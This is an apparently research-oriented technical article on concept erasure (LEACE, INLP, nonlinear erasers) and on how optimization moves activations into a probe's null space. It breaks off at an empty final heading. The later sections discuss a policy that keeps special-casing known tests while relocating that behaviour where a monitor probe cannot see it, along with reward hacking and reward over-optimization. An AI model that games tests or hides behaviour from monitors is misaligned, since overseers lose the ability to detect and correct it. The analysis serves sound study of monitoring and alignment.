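The guarantee concerns loss, so accuracy can still be above chance. Suppose a probe's scores are 1, 1 and −2 for class A and −1, −1 and 2 for class B. Both classes average zero, so logistic regression on these scores would predict a constant. Yet guessing A for every positive score and B for every negative one would be right four times out of six. The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the eraser, because the class means of new data will differ slightly.

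### The LEACE projection

Let c be the vector of covariances between each entry of the activation h and the label. For a yes-or-no concept, c points along the difference of class means. A linear eraser replaces h with Ph plus a constant, which changes the covariances from c to Pc. It therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when Pc = 0. Many matrices satisfy this condition, including the zero matrix. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, satisfies it with the smallest mean squared change to the activations.

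Whitening makes this eraser easy to find. Every entry of the new activation is a weighted sum of the old entries, and the weights must give a sum that is uncorrelated with the concept. In whitened coordinates, all entries are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, so the mean squared difference between two weighted sums is the squared distance between their weight vectors. The best permitted weights are then the orthogonal projection of the original weights onto the permitted ones. Undoing the whitening gives

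r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) Q Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ).

Here μ is the mean activation, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the direction Σ^(−1/2)c. With k classes, there are up to k − 1 such directions. For a yes-or-no concept, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − (u·(h − μ) / u·c) c, where u = Σ^(−1)c.

The vector u is, up to scale, the weight vector of a linear regression that predicts the label. LEACE thus measures the concept with a regression probe and subtracts the corresponding amount along the difference of class means. The subtracted vector is the read part for the probe u in the whitened-coordinate split.

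An orthogonal projection measures and subtracts along the same direction. LEACE generally measures along one direction and subtracts along another, which makes it an oblique projection. In the example with two noisy copies, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Weights that measure the concept | Direction of subtraction | Mean squared change | Accuracy of a new linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
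| One INLP round with the best probe | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | 2.6 | 65% |
| Projection along the difference of means | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 4.5 | 50% |
| LEACE | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | 3.6 | 50% |

The INLP round fails because it deletes the probe's direction, while the condition Pc = 0 requires deleting the difference of means. The other two methods delete the difference of means. Of the two, LEACE changes the activations less because it gives less weight to the noisier copy when it estimates how much to subtract.

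Belrose and colleagues give an example of a vector whose first entry is unrelated to the label and whose second entry is the sum of the first entry and the label. Only the second entry correlates with the label, so an orthogonal projection sets it to zero, which produces a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces the second entry with a copy of the first, which is the best available reconstruction of the part unrelated to the label. This produces a mean squared change of 1.

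They also proved that the same eraser makes the smallest change under every distance that comes from an inner product. The best eraser therefore doesn't depend on which of these distances is used, although the choice does affect how much of a change counts as unread.

In practice, LEACE removes little besides the concept. Belrose and colleagues applied it to the language model BERT's representations of short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while its accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. In *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), Fan, Sachan and colleagues used LEACE to remove information about a text's language or source from the embeddings of ten models, which turn documents into vectors for search. In one multilingual search task, the share of queries whose correct match came first rose from 0.18 to 0.83, and results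 on unrelated benchmarks did not get worse. They caution that the projection can also distort the remaining content if content and source are related.

### What nonlinear classifiers recover

A linear probe cannot detect a concept when the class means are equal, but the classes can still differ in other ways. For example, suppose two entries are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the concept is present when they differ, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) function.

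| Activation | Concept |
|---|---|
| (1, −1) | present |
| (−1, 1) | present |
| (1, 1) | absent |
| (−1, −1) | absent |

Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. LEACE leaves these activations unchanged because c is already zero. But the product of the two entries is −1 when the concept is present and 1 when it is absent. A neural network with two hidden units can also separate the classes perfectly by computing the absolute value of h₁ + h₂.

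Real activations behave much like this after linear erasure. In the GloVe experiment, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP, and with 81.6% accuracy after the single projection of Haghighatkhah and colleagues. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for LEACE in four image models. The experiments used CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of faces with labels such as "smiling", and the results are averages over 85 pairs of attributes. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear probes reached 0.538 to 0.554 and small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903, so most of the information was still in the activations, in a form that linear probes do not detect.

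Nonlinear erasers also try to remove information that nonlinear classifiers can recover, but until recently they removed only part of it. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) compared several of these erasers on BERT, with gender or race as the concept to remove. The authors trained various nonlinear classifiers to predict the concept from the erased activations and recorded the highest accuracy. In two settings on three datasets, the best earlier method left this accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

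Their own method, Obliviator, reduced it to about chance. Obliviator uses a measure of dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. LEACE removes covariance between the label and the entries of the activation, whereas this criterion measures covariance between smooth functions of the activation and functions of the label. In the XOR example, the product of the entries is one such function of the activation. With a suitable family of functions, the criterion is zero only if the activation and the concept are statistically independent. Obliviator trains a series of small networks that each lower the criterion a little while preserving information about the task.

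When the eraser had access to profession labels, erasing gender from DeepSeek-LLM-7B's activations on biographies only slightly reduced accuracy at predicting professions. The loss was greater for BERT and GPT-2. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off between erasing gender and preserving information about profession depends on how a model entangles the two concepts, and need not reflect a link between them in the world.

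Even if every classifier tested performs at chance, the activations may still depend on the concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees, and proposes one that combines independence from the concept with accurate reconstruction of the activation. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear classifier from recovering a concept without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a network could encode a concept as if with a cipher, and no feasible classifier would find it.

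### Leakage within task classes

A concept that linear probes cannot find across a whole dataset may still be easy to find within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that a classifier might recover gender from the biographies of nurses even if it could not do so across all the biographies. In their fair classification experiments, they therefore trained each INLP classifier on examples from one randomly chosen class.

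He and colleagues proved that the two goals conflict. Their main case is a hospital that shares numerical representations of chest X-rays so that others can diagnose a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which would reveal earlier treatment. Chest tubes and collapsed lungs are closely related in the data, where 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

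Suppose a linear score for collapsed lung averages 1 in patients with the condition and 0 in patients without it, whether or not they have a tube. The score then averages 0.88 over all images with a tube and 0.11 over all images without. The class means for the tube differ, so the representation does not linearly guard the tube. Making the two averages equal either removes the score's information about the diagnosis or makes its average differ between patients with and without a tube who have the same diagnosis. In the second case, the tube is linearly detectable within a diagnosis.

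LEACE produced the second outcome on 19,237 X-rays. After erasure, the strongest classifier that saw only the representations detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.804. Predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone would have reached 0.886, so an ordinary audit would have found no leakage beyond the diagnosis. But when He and colleagues compared only patients with the same diagnosis, classifiers that also received the diagnosis reached 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. On CelebA, the same comparison gave 0.860 to 0.900 after erasure, and LEACE left more than 90% of the original advantage over chance.

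LEACE also made the diagnosis harder for linear probes to predict, lowering their AUROC from 0.907 to 0.731, though that of small neural networks fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. He et al. therefore designed a variant that equalises the means within each diagnosis. It raised the linear probes' AUROC to 0.865, with about the same leakage within diagnoses (0.767). The remaining leakage was mostly nonlinear, which neither eraser addresses.

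Even when an activation is statistically independent of a concept, it can still reveal the concept when combined with other information. For example, if the task label and the concept are two independent coin flips, and the activation records only whether they match, then no one can infer the concept from the activation alone, but anyone who also knows the task label can work out the concept exactly.

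Another approach is to separate the task from the concept before erasing anything. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) measure how entangled two concepts are by erasing one and recording how much harder the other becomes to predict. They then train a transformation that reduces this interference. Applying the transformation before existing erasers improved accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by 21.89 points on average, with similar leakage.

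Someone monitoring a model would make the corresponding mistake by testing for a concept only on mixed data. A new probe that performs at chance across all conversations could still work well on conversations about medicine alone.

### Erasers during continued training

All these erasers operate on a fixed network. If training continues, the network's activations change, and the eraser may no longer match them. Suppose a network encodes a concept along (1, 1) and an eraser deletes that direction. If training then moves the concept to (1, −1), the eraser leaves it unchanged. Gradient descent will favour this change if the concept helps with the task and the task loss depends on the erased activations.

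In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for refitting the eraser during training. Their network compresses an image into 128 numbers and sends them over a noisy channel to a receiver, which performs a task. On CelebA, the task was to detect a smile and the concept to hide was gender. During the final 28 passes over the training data, they refitted a separate LEACE projection for each task class every five passes.

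Refitting the projection during training gave higher accuracy than fitting a single projection after training had ended. With refitting, the network detected smiles with 86.3% accuracy, compared with 60.7% for the single projection. On FairFace, another face dataset, where the task was to predict gender and the erased concept was race, the figures were 75.6% and 52.7%. Refitting let the network adapt to the erasure while it was still learning the task.

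Refitting improved task accuracy but made linear leakage slightly worse. A new linear probe recovered gender on CelebA with 53.8% accuracy after refitting and 50.2% after the single projection, which exactly fit the final network. Eid and colleagues did not test the case that motivates their method, in which an eraser stays fixed while the network trains around it.

Their other results also make it hard to say that refitting improved protection. When they switched off all the privacy terms, including the eraser, a nonlinear classifier recovered gender with 55.3% accuracy, the same as with the full system. Guessing gender from the smile label alone would have given 58.0%, so there was little leakage for any method to remove. The geometry implies that a fixed eraser can fail, but this experiment doesn't show how often training makes it fail. Belrose and colleagues also asked whether a network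 trained under linear erasure would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly, which refitting a linear eraser would not prevent.

### Whether the model uses the information

The model may not use the information that survives outside a probe's direction, an objection that applies to any probing result. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues proposed testing this with amnesic probing, which erases the concept at one layer, runs the rest of the model, and checks whether its predictions get worse.

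The earlier test used INLP, which made its results hard to interpret. Belrose and colleagues repeated it on BERT with parts of speech, such as noun and verb, as the concept. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still did not erase the concept completely, whereas LEACE needed to remove only 17. INLP damaged BERT's predictions most at layer 6, while LEACE did only slight damage until layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Much of the effect in the earlier test may therefore have come from deleting information other than the concept.

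The LEACE result partly supports the objection. Linear probes predict parts of speech best from earlier layers, but erasing part-of-speech information harms the model's predictions most near the end of the network. A probe's accuracy at a layer is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depend on the concept there.

A model may still use a concept after it has been erased at one layer, because a later layer may be able to recompute it. Belrose and colleagues therefore erased information about parts of speech at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations that the previous ones had already altered. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. The loss also rose sharply in the other six models they tested, so these models rely on linearly encoded information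 about parts of speech.

The size of the effect is less certain. After erasure, the four Pythia models had losses between 2.25 and 3.57 bits per byte, and three of them did worse than the 2.66 from predicting each token by its overall frequency. A model that had lost only its information about parts of speech should do better than this baseline, so some of the damage probably had other causes.

Amnesic probing can also miss information that a model uses. If linear erasure leaves the predictions unchanged, later layers may still be using the concept in a nonlinear form, as the small neural networks did on CelebA. The test also applies only to the model in its current state, since further training can change the weights of later layers so that they use information they previously didn't.

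## Why optimization moves a model in directions the readout ignores

Information about a concept often survives outside a probe's direction. Whether training makes use of it depends on the other forces acting on the model, because the readout doesn't push activations into its own null space. The argument that optimization moves a model there anyway has five steps:

1. The gradient of the score w·h + b with respect to h is w, so the readout pushes the activation only along w.
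2. A change in the null space leaves the score the same, so the readout does not resist it either.
3. Some other force acts on the activation, and part of that force lies in the null space.
4. Training therefore moves the activation within the null space while the score shows nothing.
5. If the movement lies outside the behavioural null space, the model's behaviour changes as well.

The first two steps are mathematics, but the third and fifth are claims about a particular model and training run that can be false. The force in the third step can come from another reward, a limit on effort or capacity, features that share weights, or undirected drift.

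### Another reward

Suppose a policy earns a task reward whose gradient with respect to the activation is g = (3, 0, 4), and a probe has weights w = (1, 0, 0). To first order, the step of length 1 that most increases the reward is g/5 = (0.6, 0, 0.8). It raises the reward by about 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 and the probe's score by 0.6.

If training has to hold the score fixed, the first entry can't change. The best remaining step is (0, 0, 1), which raises the reward by 4, a fifth less than without the constraint. With g = (3, 0, 0), no step that holds the score fixed changes the reward.

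For any g and w, the best step that leaves the score unchanged is in the direction of g − (g·w / w·w) w, the component of g in the null space. A unit step in this direction gains |g| sin φ, the length of that component, where φ is the angle between g and w. An unconstrained unit step gains |g|, so training keeps a fraction sin φ of the gain. In the first example, cos φ is 3/5, so training keeps 4/5 of the gain.

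With several probes, φ is the angle between g and the subspace that their weight vectors span. If k independent probes point in random directions, the remaining share of the gain is about √(1 − k/d). A hundred such probes on a 4,096-dimensional activation leave about 99% of the gain, and it would take 3,072 to halve it. A single probe along g removes all of it, so the direction of the probes matters far more than their number.

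Developers more often subtract a penalty than impose a strict constraint. Subtracting λ times the score changes the gradient from g to g − λw, which is (3 − λ, 0, 4) in the example. The score stays fixed at λ = 3 and falls when λ is larger. The third entry of the gradient is 4 for every λ, so a stronger penalty does not reduce the push in the null space.

The constraint can also make the model end up relying more on the unread direction. Suppose the task reward stops growing once 3h₁ + 4h₃ reaches 10. Starting from zero, unconstrained gradient ascent stops at (1.2, 0, 1.6). If the first entry has to stay at zero, the third has to rise to 2.5 instead of 1.6 to reach the maximum reward.

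### Removing a behaviour or relocating it

The geometry doesn't determine whether the remaining gain comes from the behaviour the developer wanted to stop. Suppose the policy writes code, the task reward counts passed tests, and the probe detects code that special-cases the known tests without solving the problem. If the third entry of the activation reflects correct solutions, the penalty removes the special-casing and leaves the incentive to solve the problem. If the third entry is a second encoding of special-casing, the policy keeps special-casing the tests but encodes it in a direction the probe ignores. In both cases the share kept is 0.8 and the probe's score stays flat.

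The relocation argument assumes that a behaviour has a second encoding, and it may not have one. The erasure experiments only partly address this objection, because the model's later layers may not use a direction that a new classifier can use. If the later layers act on the concept only along w, as in the case g = (3, 0, 0), a penalty removes the behaviour.

That protection can lapse during training because g depends on the model's current state. Suppose the task reward is 3h₁ + 4h₂h₃, and h₂ and h₃ are both zero. The gradient is then (3, 0, 0), so holding the score of a probe on h₁ fixed blocks all the gain. If an unrelated change moves h₂ to 0.5, the gradient becomes (3, 0, 2), and training can keep 55% of the gain without changing the score.

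Another objection is that relocation requires a step 1/sin φ times as long to gain the same reward without changing the score. If training also penalizes movement in proportion to the squared length of the change, only a fraction sin² φ of the net benefit remains.

| Angle between g and w | Share of gain kept | Length needed for the same gain | Share of net benefit kept if movement is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
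| 90° | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 53° | 80% | 1.25 | 64% |
| 30° | 50% | 2 | 25% |
| 10° | 17% | 5.8 | 3% |
| 0° | 0% | impossible | 0% |

A well-aligned probe can therefore leave little net benefit from moving an encoding into directions the probe ignores, even when the model has another way to use the information. This works only if training penalizes the movement itself. The usual KL penalty doesn't penalize a relocated encoding that produces the same text.

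Moving an encoding to a new direction sometimes also requires several changes at once. The new encoding doesn't improve the objective until later layers respond to it, and gradient descent follows only improvements available from the current parameters. This is probably the best reason to expect that a penalty would remove some behaviours even when a second encoding is possible in principle. It doesn't apply where later layers already respond to both directions.

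### A measured case in image generation

In *RiDEx*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much reward can still be gained outside the directions that a readout registers most strongly. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion model that turns random noise into an image over a series of steps. At each step the model predicts a velocity, the direction in which the unfinished image should change. Keeping the model's weights frozen, they added a small vector to one of these predictions, let the model finish the image, and recorded the change in reward.

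The rewards were HPSv2 and PickScore, two models that predict which images people prefer. The readouts were the image embeddings of CLIP and DINOv2, two vision networks that turn an image into a vector, rather than reward heads or concept probes. Yan and colleagues estimated a limited set of directions in which a change to the velocity strongly affected the embedding. They then split the reward gradient into a part within those directions and a part orthogonal to them, and rescaled each to the length of the full gradient.

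The parallel part changed the embeddings strongly but achieved less than 40% of the full gradient's gain. The orthogonal part achieved more than 95% of that gain, raising HPSv2 by 1.55 and 1.60 points with the two readouts, and PickScore by 0.44 and 0.45. The sine rule accounts for both percentages, because if the reward responds linearly, they are the cosine and sine of the same angle. A sine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.31.

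The orthogonal part is not an exact null space, because the embeddings may also respond to directions outside the estimated set. The experiment shows that the reward could be raised outside the readout's main directions, but because no training took place, it doesn't show that an optimizer would end up there.

Yan and colleagues also rotated the added vector away from the reward's gradient while keeping its length fixed. On HPSv2, the gain was 1.625 along the gradient and 0.005 at 90 degrees to it. On PickScore, it was 0.456 and −0.002. Each score therefore gave almost no incentive to move at right angles to its gradient, as the first two steps of the argument require.

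### Limited effort and capacity

Optimizing a readout can move an activation in the readout's null space if some limit forces a trade-off between what the readout measures and what it doesn't. Normalisation is a simple example. Suppose a network divides an activation's entries by their root mean square, and the readout then takes only the first entry. The activation (1, 1, 1) has a root mean square of 1, so it stays the same. Raising the first entry to 3 gives (3, 1, 1), which normalises to about (1.57, 0.52, 0.52). The score rises, and the two unread entries roughly halve.

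Economists have also studied this kind of trade-off. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. In their model, an employer benefits from a worker's effort on several tasks and observes noisy measures of some of them. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the measures. The worker bears the cost of effort and dislikes risk.

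With one measured and one unmeasured task, and a worker who puts some effort into both, the best bonus rate without measurement noise is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₂₂ is how quickly further effort on the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of that task, and C₁₂ is how quickly it gets harder as the worker does more of the measured task. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best bonus rate is 0.5, half of what it would be if the tasks did not interact. At a ratio of 1, the best rate is zero. If effort on one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative. At −0.5, the best rate is 1.5, because the bonus also improves the unmeasured task.

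Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved a more extreme result, about a home contractor. The contractor divides the same kind of effort between measurable work, such as finishing on time, and unmeasurable work, such as attention to detail. The job is worthless without some unmeasurable work, and the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Any bonus for the measurable work leads the contractor to put all effort into it, so the best contract pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

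For a language model, the scarce resource could be response length, computation per response, or network capacity. The sign of C₁₂ then determines whether optimizing a readout harms or helps the qualities it misses. If the same reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and clearer, rewarding accuracy alone also improves clarity. Raising the reward for a quality that the readout measures badly does not always help. *misaligned agents* (2026), which extends the theory to managers who allocate resources, finds that stronger incentives on a poorly measured dimension would increase gaming, and proposes choosing a different kind of manager.

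Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but every attribute uses up a shared resource. They prove that if the robot optimizes the proxy indefinitely and settles at some state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy.

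Their main example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a utility of 16. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, optimization passes through (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility is 20, and ends at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where utility is 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises and then falls below its starting point.

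Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give the exact condition under which such losses can become arbitrarily large. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result depends on attributes competing for the shared resource, because the robot has no reason to lower an omitted attribute that uses none of it. They also prove that every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility if the robot holds all omitted attributes constant and the proxy's values for the rest match the person's, which gives a theoretical reason to penalize changes in unmonitored attributes.

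*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, by Wang and Huang (2026), applies the economic model to AI systems. It assumes that quality has N dimensions, that evaluation covers K < N of them, that the AI responds to evaluation, and that effort is limited. The AI acts as if it weighted each dimension by a times the evaluator's weight plus 1 − a times the weight in the developer's true objective. Unmeasured dimensions get only the second term. Wang and Huang prove that each unmeasured dimension then gets no more effort than it should, and that the overall result is worse than the best possible one. For the loss to be strict, the ideal allocation must put effort into more than one dimension, which it does if the first bit of effort on each is extremely productive.

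The loss in quality may be small. Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, quality on each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluator weights the first dimension correctly but omits the second. With a = 0.5, the second dimension gets 20% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%, but total quality is only 5% below the best possible. With a = 0.9, the second dimension gets 1% of the effort and total quality is 23% below the best possible.

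Wang and Huang also compute a distortion index for each dimension, which is the ratio of the blended weight to the developer's own weight. They predict too much effort on dimensions where the ratio is above 1. Unmeasured dimensions all have the lowest ratio, 1 − a. They suggest using a reward model's gradients to compute the ratios before deployment. If qualities are correlated, effort on measured ones also improves unmeasured ones, which weakens the distortion but eliminates it only if the correlation is perfect.

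The paper's argument about single scores is weaker. It claims that a reward model with one output covers only one dimension of quality, and so controls only 1/N of quality space. But in the paper's model, the developer's true objective is also one number, a weighted sum of all the dimensions. A reward model that computed exactly that sum would also have N − 1 null directions, and optimizing it would give the best possible result. The harm comes from the angle between the score's gradient and the true objective's gradient, and the size of the null space is a poor guide to that angle.

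*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence on how often optimizing a proxy reward lowers the true reward. It describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so it is a linear readout of the policy. The achievable frequencies form a bounded shape with flat sides. Optimizing the proxy first moves the policy straight along the proxy's weights. When the policy reaches a side, it has to continue along that side, in the direction of the weights' projection onto it, and the true reward may begin to fall.

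Limits on what a policy can do make it possible for optimizing a proxy to lower the true reward. In small artificial environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. If the angle between the true reward and the proxy is at most φ, the true reward can't fall while each unit of movement raises the proxy by at least sin φ times as much as an unobstructed unit would. Stopping once the gain fell below this threshold prevented every decline but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

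### Features that share weights

Training changes activations by changing weights, so an activation may not move along w even though the readout's gradient with respect to it points along w. Suppose two weights a₁ and a₂ produce two activation entries, h₁ = a₁ and h₂ = a₁ + a₂, and the readout uses only h₁, so w = (1, 0). Raising the score means raising a₁, which raises h₂ by the same amount as h₁. The activation therefore moves along (1, 1), which includes movement in the readout's null space, even though the readout's score is the only reward.

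Shared weights also change how much of a task's gain remains under a constraint. Suppose the task reward is h₂. Its gradient with respect to the activation is orthogonal to the readout, so the sine rule predicts no loss. But a weight change of length 1 can raise h₂ by 1.41 if both weights change equally, and only by 1 if a₁ must stay fixed, which leaves 71% of the gain. The rule gives the correct answer if φ is the angle between the gradients of the task reward and the readout's output with respect to the weights, which is 45 degrees here.

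Whole responses are coupled in a similar way. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy in which each possible response has a fixed feature vector. It shows that the change in a response's logit depends on its own reward and on the rewards of all the other responses, whose influence is proportional to how well their features align with its own. A response with a below-average reward can therefore become more likely because its features resemble those of better-rewarded responses.

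*PoEM* (2026) suggests that such coupling is common in language models. It reports that policies trained on different rewards vary along fewer directions than the rewards themselves, and that combining existing policies can predict the result of training on a new reward. These directions are in the log-probabilities of text, but if activations behave similarly, training on one readout will tend to cause changes that training on other rewards would also cause, including many that the readout doesn't measure.

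### A probe in the loss or in the reward

A developer can train with a probe on the policy's own activations in two ways. In the first, the loss includes the probe's score, so training computes how every weight affects the score of a given text. In the second, the developer subtracts the score from the reward, and reinforcement learning makes responses with above-average rewards more likely without passing gradients through the probe.

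The policy's average score is the sum, over all texts y, of the probability π(y) times the score s(y). Both depend on the policy's weights, so the gradient has two parts:

Σ π(y) s(y) ∇log π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇s(y).

The first part changes which texts the policy writes, and the second changes how the policy encodes a given text. Training uses only the first part when the probe is in the reward, and only the second when the probe is in a loss on fixed texts.

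For example, suppose a policy writes two responses equally often, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, for an average of 0.5. A penalty in the reward lowers the average by making the lower-scoring response more common, while a penalty in the loss can lower the other response's score to 0.1 without changing how often the policy writes it.

Placing the probe in the reward therefore removes the most direct pressure on the encoding. It also gives training much less information, because each sampled response yields one number, while the gradient through a probe gives a value for every entry of the activation. The difference was large in the image experiments, where a step along HPSv2's own gradient changed the score by 1.56 on average, against 0.0023 for a random step of the same length. In training, Yan and colleagues' gradient-based method reached a standard method's best scores on the two preference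 rewards with 15 and 29 times less GPU time. On two tasks without usable reward gradients, another version of their method was only 2.0 and 2.6 times faster. The methods also differ in other ways, so gradients may not explain the entire gap.

How strongly a reward trains the policy also depends on how much the reward differs between samples. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to write useful practice tasks, found that an accurate probe can still provide almost no training signal if it gives nearly the same reward to everything the policy writes. If the same probe were used in the loss instead, its gradient would still be w for every sample.

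Shang and colleagues give another reason for optimism. In their simplified policy, reward errors barely affect training if they occur only on responses that the initial policy almost never produces. This guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. With feature vectors of length at most 1 and reward errors of at most 1, it keeps the policy within 1% of the one that correct rewards would produce only if the initial probability of those responses is below about one in a million for one unit of training time, or about 4 in 100 billion for two. These are worst-case bounds, and real training may tolerate higher probabilities.

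Selection works on anything that varies between samples. If several responses show the same behaviour but the probe scores some of them lower, reinforcement favours those. The update changes weights that also shape the encoding, so the encoding can shift even though no gradient passes through the probe. Selection alone was effective when Prasad and colleagues used probe scores to pick the best of up to 256 attempts at correcting a hallucination, and success rates kept rising with the number of attempts. The probes agreed with the goal in that case, but where they disagree, the same selection would favour the probes' errors.

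Prasad and colleagues and *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* both run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so the policy can't raise the score by changing how it encodes text. The frozen probe still has a null space, and the policy can move towards texts that differ in ways that don't affect the score.

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), which uses one probe in both placements at once, notes that equal penalty coefficients don't imply equal pressure, because its monitors differ in units and gradient pathways. The mathematics supports the conclusion that putting the probe in the reward removes the direct route to a changed encoding and probably slows the others, but only training experiments can determine by how much.

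### Drift and exploitation

Training also moves activations for reasons unrelated to the readout, such as noise in the sampled gradients or learning about other things. Almost all of a random change lies in a probe's null space, so we should expect any training to cause movement there.

Random changes accumulate slowly. Ten thousand independent steps of length 0.01 in random directions end about 1 unit from the start, while the same steps in a single direction end 100 units away. Actual drift is usually between the two, because training on a task keeps pushing the model in related directions.

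*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studies how models change under reinforcement learning with random rewards. The rewards carry no information about whether an answer is correct, so any consistent change in accuracy has to come from the training procedure and the starting model. On synthetic grade-school mathematics, the paper describes three stages in how checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 respond: dormant, receptive and autodidactic. How much a model changes under random rewards therefore depends on its state when that training begins.

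The amount that encodings drift during ordinary reinforcement learning seems to vary. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that the same prompt and response produced significantly different activations at different training steps of one policy. In Prasad and colleagues' run, however, the original probes still worked after 360 steps. These findings are compatible because a large change in activations need not lie along the directions that a given probe uses.

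Exploitation is movement that the objective rewards because the readout doesn't detect it. Drift is movement that would occur even if the objective didn't include the readout. In the earlier example with a capped task reward, the third entry reached 1.6 without the probe constraint and 2.5 with it, so only the additional 0.9 is exploitation.

If a probe has failed because of drift, a developer may only need to fit a new one to the current activations. But if the model was exploiting the probe, putting the new probe into the same objective recreates the incentive to exploit it, this time through a different null space.

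The probe's score alone is often not enough to distinguish the two. In early experiments for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), logistic-regression probes that used the average activation or only the last token were highly sensitive to response length, and became unreliable as responses grew longer during training. The responses may have grown because longer answers earned more task reward, or partly because length lowered the probe's score. A control run with the same task reward but no probe in the objective could separate these explanations. If responses grow just as long in that run, the probe did not cause the growth.

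## What reward heads misread and what they miss

A linear reward head misreads a feature when it gives weight to something that should not count, such as the length of an answer, and misses a feature when it gives no weight to something that should count, such as a caveat the reader needs. Optimization pushes a policy towards the features the head misreads, while the features it misses lie in its null space.

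### How a misreading and a miss combine

Suppose a policy answers legal questions, and the reward model's activation has three entries. They measure the soundness of the reasoning, the number of citations, and the number of caveats, each in standard deviations across the starting model's answers. An answer's real value is its soundness plus its caveats, so extra citations add nothing. The head has weights w = (1, 2, 0), so it misreads citations as valuable and misses the value of caveats.

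Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a formula that gives the result of training in a case like this. If the properties follow a normal distribution and the reward is linear, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty shifts the average of each property by

Cov(property, reward) / β.

Let β be 1, and suppose answers with more citations tend to have fewer caveats (covariance −0.6), while soundness is independent of both. Soundness then rises by 1 and citations rise by 2. Caveats fall by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 because they vary with citations, which the head rewards, but this does not lower the reward. The reward rises by 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, while the real value changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2.

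| Weights of the head | Soundness | Citations | Caveats | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0), the original | +1 | +2 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| (1, 0, 0), no weight on citations | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| (1, 2, 1), added weight on caveats | +1 | +1.4 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| (1, 0, 1), both corrections | +1 | −0.6 | +1 | +2 |

Removing the weight on citations stops the decline in caveats, because the reward for citations caused it. Adding weight on caveats leaves that cause in place but offsets most of its effect. Caveats increase only when the head has both corrections.

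Reward over-optimization occurs when a policy's score keeps rising while its real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimized policies against the smaller models. As the policies moved away from the starting model, the large model's score first rose and then fell. They treated the reward model as fixed. Researchers have since looked inside reward models for the cues that cause this fall in quality, removed those cues, and studied how optimization affects the edited reward.

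### Errors on matched pairs of answers

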